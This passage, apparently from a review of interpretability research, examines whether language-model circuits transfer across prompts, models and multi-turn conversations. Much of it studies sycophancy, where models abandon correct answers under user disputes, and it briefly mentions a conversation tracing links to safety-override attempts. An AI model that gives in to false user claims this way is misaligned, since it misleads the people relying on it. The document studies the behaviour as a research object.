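A circuit's faithfulness may drop on new prompts because the circuit doesn't run on them, because the model uses a different circuit for them, or because the contrasting prompts now measure something else. Each cause needs a different test.

| Problem | Test | Result that indicates the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit does not run on the new inputs | Run the full model on the new prompts | The full model fails too |
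| The model uses another circuit | Ablate the old circuit in the full model, and search again on the new prompts | The model succeeds without the old circuit, and the new circuit explains the behaviour |
| The contrasting prompts measure something else | Keep the circuit and the original prompts, but change the contrast or the form of ablation | The score changes substantially |

It makes sense to check the full model first, because a circuit can't explain an ability that the model lacks. When Rai and colleagues labelled the boxes with colours instead of letters, Qwen answered only 57% of the two-box questions correctly. Its score was almost the same as with everything ablated, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula was close to zero. The circuit for boxes with letters had a faithfulness of 2.49 on these prompts. They excluded the pair because the noise threshold was about 122 percentage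 points.

Changing the prompts can also change the contrast. Rai and colleagues built the contrasting prompt by replacing two names in the IOI variant with three people, two of whom act together, but only one name in the other IOI variants. One of their seven pairs with no transfer compares this variant with one that replaces a single name, so part of that failure may come from the contrast. The list-position variants don't have this problem because they all use the same replacement rule. In their study of gender bias, Haklay and colleagues saw several reasonable ways to build contrasting prompts, each of which would favour different components, so they used averages over all types of prompt instead.

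Changing the ablation would also expose S2 Hacking. If the researcher restores the paths from the repeated "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition, the circuit receives the same conflicting evidence as the full model, and its advantage should shrink. The researcher can locate the problem before such a test by comparing where each head attends in the circuit and in the full model, as Nainani and colleagues did.

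A circuit found on one set of prompts can fail on another just because it lacks a few edges that the new wording requires. Exchanging circuits between the two sets tests only whether each is sufficient, so a failure does not show that the model has switched mechanisms. Ablating the old circuit in the full model on the new prompts can help distinguish the two cases. If the behaviour collapses, the model probably still relies on much of the old circuit, and the researcher should look for what to add to it. If the behaviour survives, the model has another route, but this may be a backup that became active because of the ablation. The researcher then needs to check whether the parts of the new circuit were already contributing before the ablation.

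## From one model to others

A researcher can test a circuit on new prompts by running the same parts of the model on them. Another model has different parts, so the researcher has to define what would count as the same circuit before looking for it.

### Heads without common names

Each layer adds the sum of its heads' outputs to the residual stream, so the order of heads within a layer doesn't matter. Suppose a circuit uses heads 3 and 7 of layer 5, and someone renumbers the layer so that they become heads 1 and 10. The model's outputs stay the same, but the old and new lists of heads have no overlap. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. Layers do have a fixed order, so researchers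 can at least compare the heads' depth.

A claim that a circuit carries over to another model can mean any of these:

1. The discovery method works again. The same search finds a faithful circuit in the second model, whatever that circuit contains.
2. The roles recur. Both models have, for example, heads that copy a name to the output.
3. The algorithm recurs. The roles connect in the same way and carry out the same steps.
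4. The parts sit at a similar relative depth, such as layer 9 of 12 in one model and layer 24 of 32 in the other.

Two models could both have heads that copy names but choose the name by different rules, or they could run the same algorithm at very different depths. Trott adds that parts of different models may also correspond by developing at similar times in training, or by having weights in similar regions of weight space.

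### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is that different models learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. Olah and colleagues (2020) supported it in *Zoom In* with image models, many of which had curve detectors in their early layers. The best-known example in language models is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If the current token has occurred earlier in the prompt, an induction head attends to the token that followed it there and copies that token. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. According to Trott, induction heads occur in models of various sizes, work with the same kind of earlier head, develop similarly during training and tend to be at similar relative depths. They may be an unusually favourable case for universality, since detecting repeated sequences helps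 any model to predict text.

Small networks trained on arithmetic gave a more mixed result. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a family of tasks that includes addition modulo 113, where the sum wraps around to 0 at 113. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the network's logit for the answer $c$ is roughly a weighted sum of terms

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

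over a few frequencies $k$. If $a = 60$ and $b = 70$, every term reaches its maximum of 1 at $c = 17$, because $130 - 17 = 113$. Any frequency therefore favours the right answer, and using several of them increases its lead.

Four networks with different random starting points used three or four frequencies each, and only one frequency appeared in more than one network. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a general procedure but the particular circuits that implement it are largely arbitrary. Strong universality would require the same circuits in every similarly trained network.

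Trott looked for regularities across random seeds in language models. The experiment covered nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. For each head $h$ and each sentence of $n$ tokens, it measured the average attention to the preceding token,

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. In all four sizes, heads that specialise in the preceding token emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest $R_h$ in each model. The position of these heads varied much more, especially between sizes. Timing is therefore a more reliable guide than location for this kind of head, though an attention pattern alone doesn't establish what a head contributes to the output.

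Studies of larger language models also found more consistency in procedures than in components. Lieberum and colleagues (2023) applied standard circuit methods to multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that the methods still worked, but that the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represented. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through training in Pythia models of different sizes. They found that similar algorithms recurred although the components that carried them out changed, according to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites a 2024 study that found similar mechanisms in transformers and in Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a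 running state. Mamba has no attention heads to match with those of a transformer, so the similarity can only concern roles or algorithms.

### Mapping a small model's circuit onto a larger one

If components correspond across models, it should be possible to learn the correspondence. Shao and colleagues tried this with heads and MLP blocks. They put the attribution scores from a small model into a vector $s_S$ and multiply it by a matrix $W$ to predict scores for the large model:

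$$\hat{s}_L = s_S W$$

For Meta's Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, $W$ links 528 components in the smaller model to 700 in the larger one. To train $W$, the researchers blend normal and contrasting activations according to the predicted scores, much as in Matryoshka attribution. They then adjust $W$ to keep the large model's output close to normal while few components keep a high weight. Training requires many runs of the large model but no circuit search in it.

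In the hardest test, $W$ is trained on five tasks and applied to a sixth. For a mapping from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion-parameter one, the predicted circuits had an average area under the faithfulness curve of 0.44, compared with 0.25 for an untrained matrix and 0.38 for a direct search in the larger model. Shuffling the small model's scores lowered the average to about 0.30, so the mapping uses information about which components matter. The test is easier for four of the six tasks because the training set includes a closely related task, such as subtraction when the test is addition. IOI has no closely related task, and its predicted circuit scored 0.31, compared with 0.28 when the scores were shuffled.

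A fixed map that matched each layer only to those nearest it in relative depth scored 0.25 on every task, the same as the untrained matrix. This map doesn't separate the heads that matter from the others in a layer, so useful heads may still sit at similar depths.

Shao and colleagues report that transfer weakens as the size gap between models grows and is worse between Qwen-2.5 models. Their results on multiple-choice questions about an object's colour support this. The scores for the learned map are the best of several training setups, and the last column shows how the other two scores compare after the untrained matrix's score is subtracted from each.

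| Small model to large model | Untrained map | Learned map | Direct search | Gain from learned map, as a share of gain from direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
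| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

The learned map does about equally well for all three Llama pairs, but the direct search scores only 0.47 in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.02 in the larger one. The map therefore appears to succeed from 1 to 3 billion parameters largely because the direct search is weak there. In Qwen, a small model's circuit is very little help in knowing where to look in a larger one, at least with a map of this kind.

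### Shared concepts at different depths

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares two models that specialise in computer code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. Its "circuits" are just sets of neurons that respond to a construct in a programming language, such as a `for` loop. Let $A$ be the neurons active on every prompt containing the loop, and $B$ the neurons active when the word "for" appears outside that role, for example in a comment. The concept fraction is the share of $A$ that is not in $B$. If $A$ has 200 neurons and 160 of them are also in $B$, the concept fraction is 0.2.

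The same constructs tended to have high concept fractions in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.638 over 58 Python constructs and 0.673 over 57 Rust constructs. But in both languages, the fractions peaked at different depths in the two models, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The difference remains when depth is measured relative to the number of layers, since the peak is almost two thirds of the way through Qwen and about a fifth of the way through DeepSeek.

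Some of the agreement may come from the prompts, because both models received the same keywords and Wilam attributes the concept fraction largely to how ambiguous a keyword is. The difference in depth may also depend on counting a neuron as active when its value exceeds 0.5, since typical activation sizes can differ between models. Wilam ablated the neuron sets only in Qwen and only for Python, where four constructs gave clear results. The study is reasonable evidence that a layer number from one model is a poor guide to another, but weaker evidence that the models process code in the same way.

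*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a similar split between GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. It groups tasks by how similar their gradients are and finds nearly the same families in both models, such as number comparison and subject-verb agreement. The components that all tasks share are in early layers in GPT-2 but in middle and late layers in Pythia. Gradients were noisier in Pythia, which may have made the result less clear. The models are the same size, so size can't explain the difference.

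### When models seem to differ in kind

Other studies report that a behaviour is concentrated in one model and spread out in another. This difference can be real, but it can also arise because the intervention is not equivalent in the two models.

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) gave three models 677 school mathematics problems in two versions. The second version changed the characters' names or the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars", without changing the answer. For each model, they took 60 problems that it solved only in the original version. They tried to repair each failure by copying hidden states from the original run into the run on the changed version, one layer at a time, at the tokens where the versions differ.

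| Model | Share of problems where the change caused an error | Failures repaired by copying hidden states | Failures repaired by setting one MLP block to zero | Failures repaired by the best lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 (71.7%) | 46 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 (5.0%) | 21 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues conclude that failures are localised in Llama and distributed in Qwen and Mistral. The copying test is strong evidence that Llama differs from the other two in some way. But in Qwen, where copying never worked, setting the output of a single MLP block to zero corrected almost half of the failures. In Mistral, setting the output of one attention block to zero corrected 27 of 60. A failure that disappears when one block is removed is hard to describe as distributed, although removing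 a block could also correct the answer by luck.

The copying test may also suit some models better than others. Rewriting a number can change how many tokens it takes up, and models divide text into tokens differently. Copying by position could then put a state in the wrong place more often in one model than in another. The lasting fixes, which shift activations or retrain a few layers, show a difference between models in the same direction as the copying test, but the difference is much smaller.

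A second contrast is between architectures. Venkatesh compared Pythia with Qwen2.5 and counted how many attention heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to do 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task. The number was far smaller for Qwen. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. In Pythia, each head has its own keys and values.

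In Qwen, groups of six or seven heads share values, so ablating one set disables the whole group. This makes the counts hard to compare, so the last column of the table converts Qwen's ablations into heads.

| Task | Pythia, ablations needed | Qwen2.5, ablations needed | Qwen2.5, heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 6, 7 |
| Induction on random tokens | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 | up to 14, 36, 42 |
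| Facts that all sizes know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 6, 7 |

(The entries run from the smallest to the largest model. The smallest Pythia can't do the induction task. For facts in the smallest Qwen, the paper's text gives eight ablations where its table gives one.)

When circuits are measured in heads, Pythia's are slightly more concentrated than Qwen's for IOI, and there is no clear difference for induction. Only factual recall still shows a large gap between the two. But in the two larger Qwen models, the important group for factual recall is in the first layer, and the same group matters most for IOI. The two tasks have little in common except that both need the model to process its input, so the group may be necessary without being specific to either, much like GPT-2's first MLP block. Venkatesh compared the group with random heads in middle layers, which can't rule this out.

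The two families also differ in training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so isolating the effect of architecture would require matched models that differ only in the type of attention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* illustrates another risk of comparing a few models. Across five Pythia models together, the share of edges common to all word-frequency conditions had a correlation of 0.96 with circuit size, but within individual models the correlation averaged 0.01. The strong relationship came entirely from differences between models, which vary in size, accuracy and redundancy at the same time.

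### Sycophancy in twelve models

The broadest recent evidence for transfer concerns sycophancy. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, to find out whether the same heads respond to a user's false belief and to a false statement on its own. This is a narrower target than the general trait of sycophancy, for which an earlier study needed about 100,000 edges in one Qwen model.

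For each head, Pandey measured how much its average output changed between prompts with a true claim and prompts with a false one, and ranked the heads by the size of that change. Pandey then compared the lists of the top $\sqrt{N}$ heads for each task, where $N$ is the number of heads in the model. Two random lists of that length would share about one head. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, and its two lists of 72 shared 57. Across all twelve models, the lists shared 40–87% of their heads. Unrelated tasks such as judging sentiment also shared heads, at 4 to 7 times the chance level, so some of this overlap is general reuse of heads across tasks.

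What recurs across the twelve models is a relation between two tasks inside each model. The rankings don't show that the heads in one model do the same work as those in another, or even that they cause the behaviour. The causal tests cover fewer models:

- In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. Accuracy also held steady in Qwen3-8B, but it was 50% both before and after, which is what guessing would give on true-or-false questions.
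- Three kinds of intervention on the shared heads had consistent effects in five models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.
- Pandey traced connections between heads in only two models, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Each connection mattered to a similar degree for both tasks, with correlations of at least 0.98.
- Ablating the shared heads disrupted the behaviour in Mistral-7B but not at 70 billion parameters, where they were sufficient but not necessary.

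The evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism is strong in two models and quite good in several others. Pandey attributes the failed necessity test to greater redundancy in large models. This explanation is plausible, but both 70-billion-parameter models come from the Llama family.

Shared heads can carry different information, as with the translated IOI prompts. In the five models tested, many of the heads that respond to factual errors also respond when a user states an opinion that has no right answer, but they then write in an almost unrelated direction.

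### What post-training changes

Two versions of one model are easier to compare than two different models. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through further stages, together called post-training. Each head starts a stage with the weights it had at the end of the previous one, so a label such as "head 7 of layer 15" refers to the corresponding head in both versions.

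Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share their pretraining but not their post-training. In Pandey's tests, the older version was sycophantic 39% of the time and the newer one 3.5%. The overlap between the lists of heads fell only slightly, from 57 to 51 of 72. So a model's behaviour can change a lot without a large change in which heads respond.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced such a mechanism stage by stage. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue towards a wrong option. The cues included a user saying "I think the answer is B", an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a fake earlier answer from the model. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they replaced the outputs of eight attention heads with the outputs those heads produced without the cue. This reversed 69–92% of the switches to the wrong option across four types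 of cue, compared with at most 8% for random heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

Several results suggest that these heads come from pretraining. Most of the pretrained models already followed cues when the question was plain text. Post-training seemed to create the problem because most of these models rarely answered correctly at all in chat format. After training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B followed cues in chats too. The same eight heads that researchers had found in Meta's own assistant version, which had the same pretraining, accounted for 54–73% of this model's switches.

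Copying the pretrained query and output weights of the important heads into assistant models hardly changed how often those models followed cues. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a copied head still gets its input from the other layers, which are post-trained.

Two public training pipelines, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, end with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Gupta and colleagues found that a cue raised the probability of the wrong option more after this stage than before it in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out why, they swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after the stage. If a cue raises the wrong option's probability by 0.30 in the earlier model and 0.40 in the later one, and the swap brings the earlier model's increase to 0.37, then the swap reproduces 70% of the difference.

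The real swaps moved 61–73% in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, in both directions. One control failed at first because random sets of layers in Tulu-3 moved just as much when they included layer 17, which contains an important head further along the route. New random sets, which avoided all the layers involved, moved less than 30%. The researchers designed these sets after the first failure, so the control is good but not fully independent.

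Models that share a circuit can still behave very differently. Meta's assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B was clearly less affected by cues than Tulu-3, which starts from the same pretrained model. In plain-text comparisons across six model families, post-training made models follow cues less in four families and possibly more in one. The circuit played only a modest role when models answered in their own words instead of choosing a letter.

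Even when an old circuit survives, it may lack components that later training needs. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) tested training that changes only components located beforehand. On an arithmetic task, this training worked best when about 3,000 to 3,500 components could change, nearly 80% of those available. A smaller selection based on the model's current state left out components that became useful later.

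### From the sample to frontier models

Twelve successes in twelve models sound conclusive, but they leave room for many exceptions. Suppose a finding fails in a fraction $p$ of all models, and researchers draw $n$ models independently. The probability that it holds in every one of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

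$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The finding held in all 12 models tested, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at 22%. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 successes in a row. The limit is higher for the tests that matter most, at 45% for the interventions that worked in five models and 78% for the connections that Pandey traced in two.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the models aren't independent draws. Four of the twelve come from Alibaba's Qwen series and three from Google's Gemma 2. If models from the same company always gave the same result, the sample would effectively be five draws and the limit would be 45%. Pandey also chose models that a particular software package supports. Trott notes that nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be, so it's unclear which population these percentages describe.

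The sample leaves out the leading proprietary models of 2026. According to Shao and colleagues, most direct circuit searches use models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. The largest models in Pandey's rankings have 70 to 72 billion, but connections are traced only in models of up to 14 billion. Developers of the leading proprietary models keep the weights private, so outsiders can't patch or ablate anything inside them. The developers generally don't publish parameter counts either, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap in size is. The study of Chinchilla was possible because the researchers worked at DeepMind, and Anthropic's researchers can also trace circuits in their own company's models.

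Outsiders can still test what a proposed algorithm predicts about a model's answers, for example by repeating the right name in IOI prompts, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 Small. If the model becomes less confident or makes more errors, the prediction holds, but the model could still be using a different algorithm. A result of no change counts against the proposed algorithm, unless the task is so easy for the model that any effect is too small to measure.

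## From a single turn to a conversation

Nearly all the circuits described so far explain how a model responds to one short prompt. Assistants also hold conversations made up of turns, each a message from the user or a reply from the model. A model working as an agent may write pages of reasoning, call tools and read the results before it answers. Researchers can ask whether a circuit carries over to these settings, as they do for new wordings and new models, but the standard method relies on conditions that a conversation doesn't meet.

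### What the standard method needs

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) meets these conditions well. It studies how a persuasive passage makes a model choose the wrong answer to a four-option factual question. The contrasting prompt keeps the same question and options in the same order but replaces the persuasive passage with a neutral sentence. The model has to answer with a single letter. In Llama 3, restoring one attention head in layer 17 to its output on the neutral prompt did the most to recover the right answer. That head copies whichever option it attends to.

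The method needs four things here:

- two prompts that match word for word, apart from the part under study
- one output token that settles which answer the model gave
- positions that play the same role in every prompt, such as the four options
- an input that the model did not write itself

A conversation usually lacks all four. If two users open differently, the model replies differently, and the two texts soon stop matching. A reply can concede a point in its first word, in its last sentence or only by implication. The positions of the important words also vary, which is already a problem within a single prompt. The model also generated much of the text it is responding to.

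Researchers can restore some of these conditions artificially. For example, they can write the start of the model's reply, such as "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token must be a letter. This makes the answer easy to measure, but it may differ from what the model would have written without those words.

### One dispute and four

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model correctly answers Canberra. The user replies "I think it's Sydney", and the model changes its answer. A researcher can build the contrasting prompt by changing one word, so that the user replies "I think it's Canberra", and keeping the model's first answer the same. The researcher can then start the second answer with "The capital is" and use the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney" as the output measure, a setup hardly more complicated than the one for IOI.

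Now suppose the model holds out for longer, and the user disputes the answer four times. After the first dispute the model repeats that the capital is Canberra, after the second it calls the confusion understandable, and after the third it grants that sources may differ. After the fourth it answers Sydney. If $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ is the model's reply, then

$$r_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid u_1, r_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, u_t)$$

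where $\pi$ is the model's probability distribution over replies. Every reply becomes part of the input for the later ones. Having written that sources may differ, the model may be more likely to answer Sydney, whatever the user says next.

Several contrasting prompts are possible, and they measure different things. The researcher could replace the four disputes with neutral remarks and keep the model's replies. The two texts would still line up, but the model would be conceding points that nobody had raised, and the comparison would not measure the effect of its concessions. The researcher could instead let the model write new replies to the neutral remarks, which would include the effect of the replies, but the texts would no longer line up. The researcher could also keep the disputes and replace only the model's replies.

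Some invented logit differences show how much this choice matters:

| | Model's earlier replies are firm | Model's earlier replies concede |
|---|---|---|
| User makes neutral remarks | 5 | 2 |
| User disputes the answer | 3 | −1 |

If the model stays firm when nobody disputes its answer and concedes when the user does, the disputes lower the measure from 5 to −1, a total effect of 6. But a researcher who keeps the conceding replies in both versions compares 2 with −1 and measures an effect of only 3. A circuit search on that pair of prompts could be perfectly accurate and still explain only half of the total effect.

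Gradient-based attribution has the same limitation. A gradient can pass back from the final answer through the activations at earlier tokens, but not through the step where the model chose one token over another. The method therefore treats "sources may differ" as if the user had written it. To explain why the model wrote those words, the researcher needs a separate search on the earlier reply. In long generated reasoning, thousands of such choices can lie between the question and the answer. In agent work, the model's choices also determine which tool results it reads.

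### Behaviour over several turns

There is good evidence that models behave differently in conversations than in single turns. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) took ordinary single-turn instructions and put up to seven related exchanges before each one. The final instruction still made sense on its own, so they could compare a model's answer at the end of the conversation with its answer to the instruction alone. Another language model judged which answer was better. A score below 50% means the judge preferred the single-turn answers.

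Nine of the ten models scored below 50%, including GPT-5 Chat at 40.2% and GPT-5.2 at 47.6%. The exception was Qwen 3 8B, at 53.2%. An older GPT-4 model wrote all the earlier replies, so the test doesn't show how models perform when those replies are their own. The gap also depends on training. Fine-tuning an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 artificial conversations raised its score from 30.1% to 42.9%.

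The information a model needs may also be spread over several messages. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, searched users' messages for nine kinds of detail, such as a budget, a location or a correction. Among conversations with at least one such detail, 32.2% of 456 commercial conversations and 24.9% of 4,534 from a public research dataset had no single message containing every kind of detail found in the conversation. In these conversations, a circuit study that used only the last message, or even the most complete one, would leave out part of the request. Tannenbaum did not measure whether the missing details changed the model's answers.

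Sycophancy also looks different over several turns. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), two small models answered factual questions in their own words, and the user then said, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 51.7%. Other researchers have built tests with repeated disputes. Results from one of these, TRUTH DECAY, showed that single-turn tests can understate how persistent sycophancy is, according to *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026).

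These results don't show that the circuits differ. A model could use the same heads in a long conversation and give worse answers because those heads have more text to attend to. The IOI experiments with names and letters also showed that accuracy can stay the same when circuits don't transfer. To learn whether the mechanism changes, researchers have to intervene on the model during a conversation.

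### Re-testing the same heads after one dispute

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, have done this for a single dispute. They selected multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly on their own but got wrong when the prompt included a sentence in which the user names a wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found heads in the first 17 layers that carry the user's opinion to the end of the prompt, before later heads retrieve an answer. Replacing the outputs of the four most important of these heads with their outputs on the prompt without the opinion cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

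The researchers then moved the opinion to a second turn. The model first answers correctly, and the user rejects the answer and names another. One prompt for patching ends just before the model's first answer and the other just before its second. Because the prompts have different lengths, the researchers patched only the last token. Only the second prompt contains the dispute and the model's first answer, so comparing the two prompts can't separate their effects.

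| Comparison of early heads | Correlation of patching effects | Heads shared by the two top tens |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion in the first message; dispute that names an answer | 0.73 | 8 |
| Dispute that names an answer; "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

The first row is good evidence that the important heads carry over from one turn to two. Two random lists of ten drawn from the 544 early heads would share 0.18 heads on average. But the test patched heads one at a time, so it doesn't show that the original group is sufficient or necessary in the two-turn dispute.

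The second row compares two conversations of the same length, so the content of the dispute seems to matter more here than the extra turn. Some heads worked against a switch to a wrong answer when the user named that answer, but promoted a switch when the user only expressed doubt. Several of them carried the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. A search on single-turn prompts would probably miss this mechanism, because "Are you sure?" makes sense only after the model has answered. The evidence is narrow, since Gemma-2-9B changed its answer after this kind of doubt on only 12 usable questions, too few to analyse.

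Genadi and colleagues' results fit the idea that the model's own words become a cause of its later behaviour, but don't prove it. While the model writes its second answer, the heads most useful for steering attend to the user's doubt and to what the model has written so far in that answer. Steering these heads lowered the share of abandoned answers to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama.

No published study appears to have found a circuit on single-turn prompts and then re-tested it over many turns, in long generated reasoning or in agent work. Chen and colleagues say that their work leaves the question of extended dialogue open. There are good reasons to expect problems in these settings, but studies have yet to test whether circuits fail to transfer to them.

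### Tracing which turn mattered

Some newer tools can follow influence across turns. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) adapts attribution graphs to conversations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the activation at each token, so a graph of its features grows with every token. Der and colleagues instead average the activations over each turn and train the autoencoder on the averages. They estimate that a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens needs about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000.

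They applied this to a 14-turn conversation from a public collection of chats, in which the assistant first refused a request, then complied, then repeated itself uselessly. They ran the transcript through Qwen-2.5-7B, which had not written the replies, so the graph shows how Qwen processes the text, not why the original model wrote it. After automatic pruning, the graph still had about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, and they picked out a small part of it by hand. That part links the repetitive output to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and that feature to earlier features about nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. With ordinary token features, the path for the same conversation led to chemical names and a data format.

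The first explanation isn't necessarily more accurate just because it is easier to believe. To check the edges, Der and colleagues changed source features in 300 other conversations and measured how the target features responded. The edge weights almost always had the right sign, but their sizes matched the measured effects less well for turn-averaged features than for token features. The match also weakened as conversations grew from two turns to six, and the researchers did not test longer ones. Averaging discards the differences between tokens, so a graph of turn-averaged features can't show which word in a turn a head responded to.

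Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, trace a claim in a model's answer back to its sources in the conversation. The method works as follows:

1. Score every earlier turn by its influence on the claim, for example by how much attention the claim's tokens pay to it, and keep the top three.
2. If one of these is a message from the user, stop there.
3. If it is a tool result, go to the turn in which the model called the tool.
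4. If it is a reply from the model, score the turns before that reply in the same way, and continue backwards.

In one example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that insurance will refund a cancelled flight. Scoring all earlier turns once gives the highest score to the cancellation notice, which contains nothing about insurance. Tracing back one step at a time leads through an earlier reply about eligibility to the customer's illness and the insurance record.

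Across four small open models, the step-by-step method found 82–94% of the original sources in the reference answers, compared with 11–38% for a single round of scoring. Other language models wrote the reference answers, and people checked some of them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score means agreement with these answers and does not establish what caused the output inside the model.

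In one comparison, they replaced attention with a score based only on how similar two passages are in meaning. The step-by-step method still found 76.5% of the sources in conversations about airlines and shops, although it used nothing from inside the model that wrote the answer. A method can therefore identify many of the right turns without any information about the circuit. Two models could also rely on the same turn but use different heads to read it. Tracing turns can help a researcher choose where to patch, but it can't replace patching.

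### A test over several turns

A direct test would start with the heads that carry a user's wrong opinion in single-turn prompts and keep that list fixed. The researcher would then use the same questions, with four disputes each, in four versions:

| Version | User's disputes | Model's replies between disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | All four together | None |
| Firm replies | One per turn | The researcher writes them, repeating the right answer |
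| Conceding replies | One per turn | The researcher writes them, increasingly doubtful |
| Free conversation | One per turn | The model writes them during the test |

The single-message version is necessary because four disputes put more pressure on the model than one, even in a single message. Nguyen and colleagues found that prompts in which several authorities endorsed a wrong answer produced more sycophancy than prompts with one, in all five models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) uses the same kind of control, a single message containing everything the user says over the conversation, which it calls an information-equivalent prompt. Any remaining difference between the single message and the conversation then comes from how the information arrives.

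Scripted replies also avoid a selection problem. In a free conversation, the model reaches the fourth dispute with its original answer only on questions where it kept that answer through the first three. Those questions may differ from the ones where it changed its answer immediately, so an apparent change of circuit could be due only to the change in questions.

For each scripted version, the researcher would write a neutral counterpart with the same replies and the same number of tokens in every message, and end both with "The capital is". Patching the chosen heads with their outputs from the neutral counterpart would show what share of the disputes' effect on the logit difference those heads account for. The researcher would compare this share with the shares for random heads from the same layers and for a new circuit found on the same version. Patching the chosen heads at every token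 from the first dispute onwards would also help, since they may act while the model reads a dispute as well as when it answers.

If the heads recover most of the effect in the single message but much less when the disputes are spread over turns, while a new circuit does well in both, that would be strong evidence that the original circuit doesn't transfer to conversations. If the drop appears only with conceding replies, the model probably uses other parts to respond to its own concessions.

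In the scripted versions, the disputes can't affect what the model writes between them. In the free conversation, the researcher would set the heads to their average outputs throughout, run each conversation many times, and record how often and after which dispute the model gives in. This ablation would have to leave accuracy about the same when nobody disputes the answer. If it prevents the model from giving in but patching at the final answer does little, the heads probably work by producing the early concessions.

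The same design would suit long reasoning and agent work, with reasoning steps or tool results replacing the replies. It should also include conversations in which the user only asks "Are you sure?", because the heads already differ in those conversations after a single dispute.
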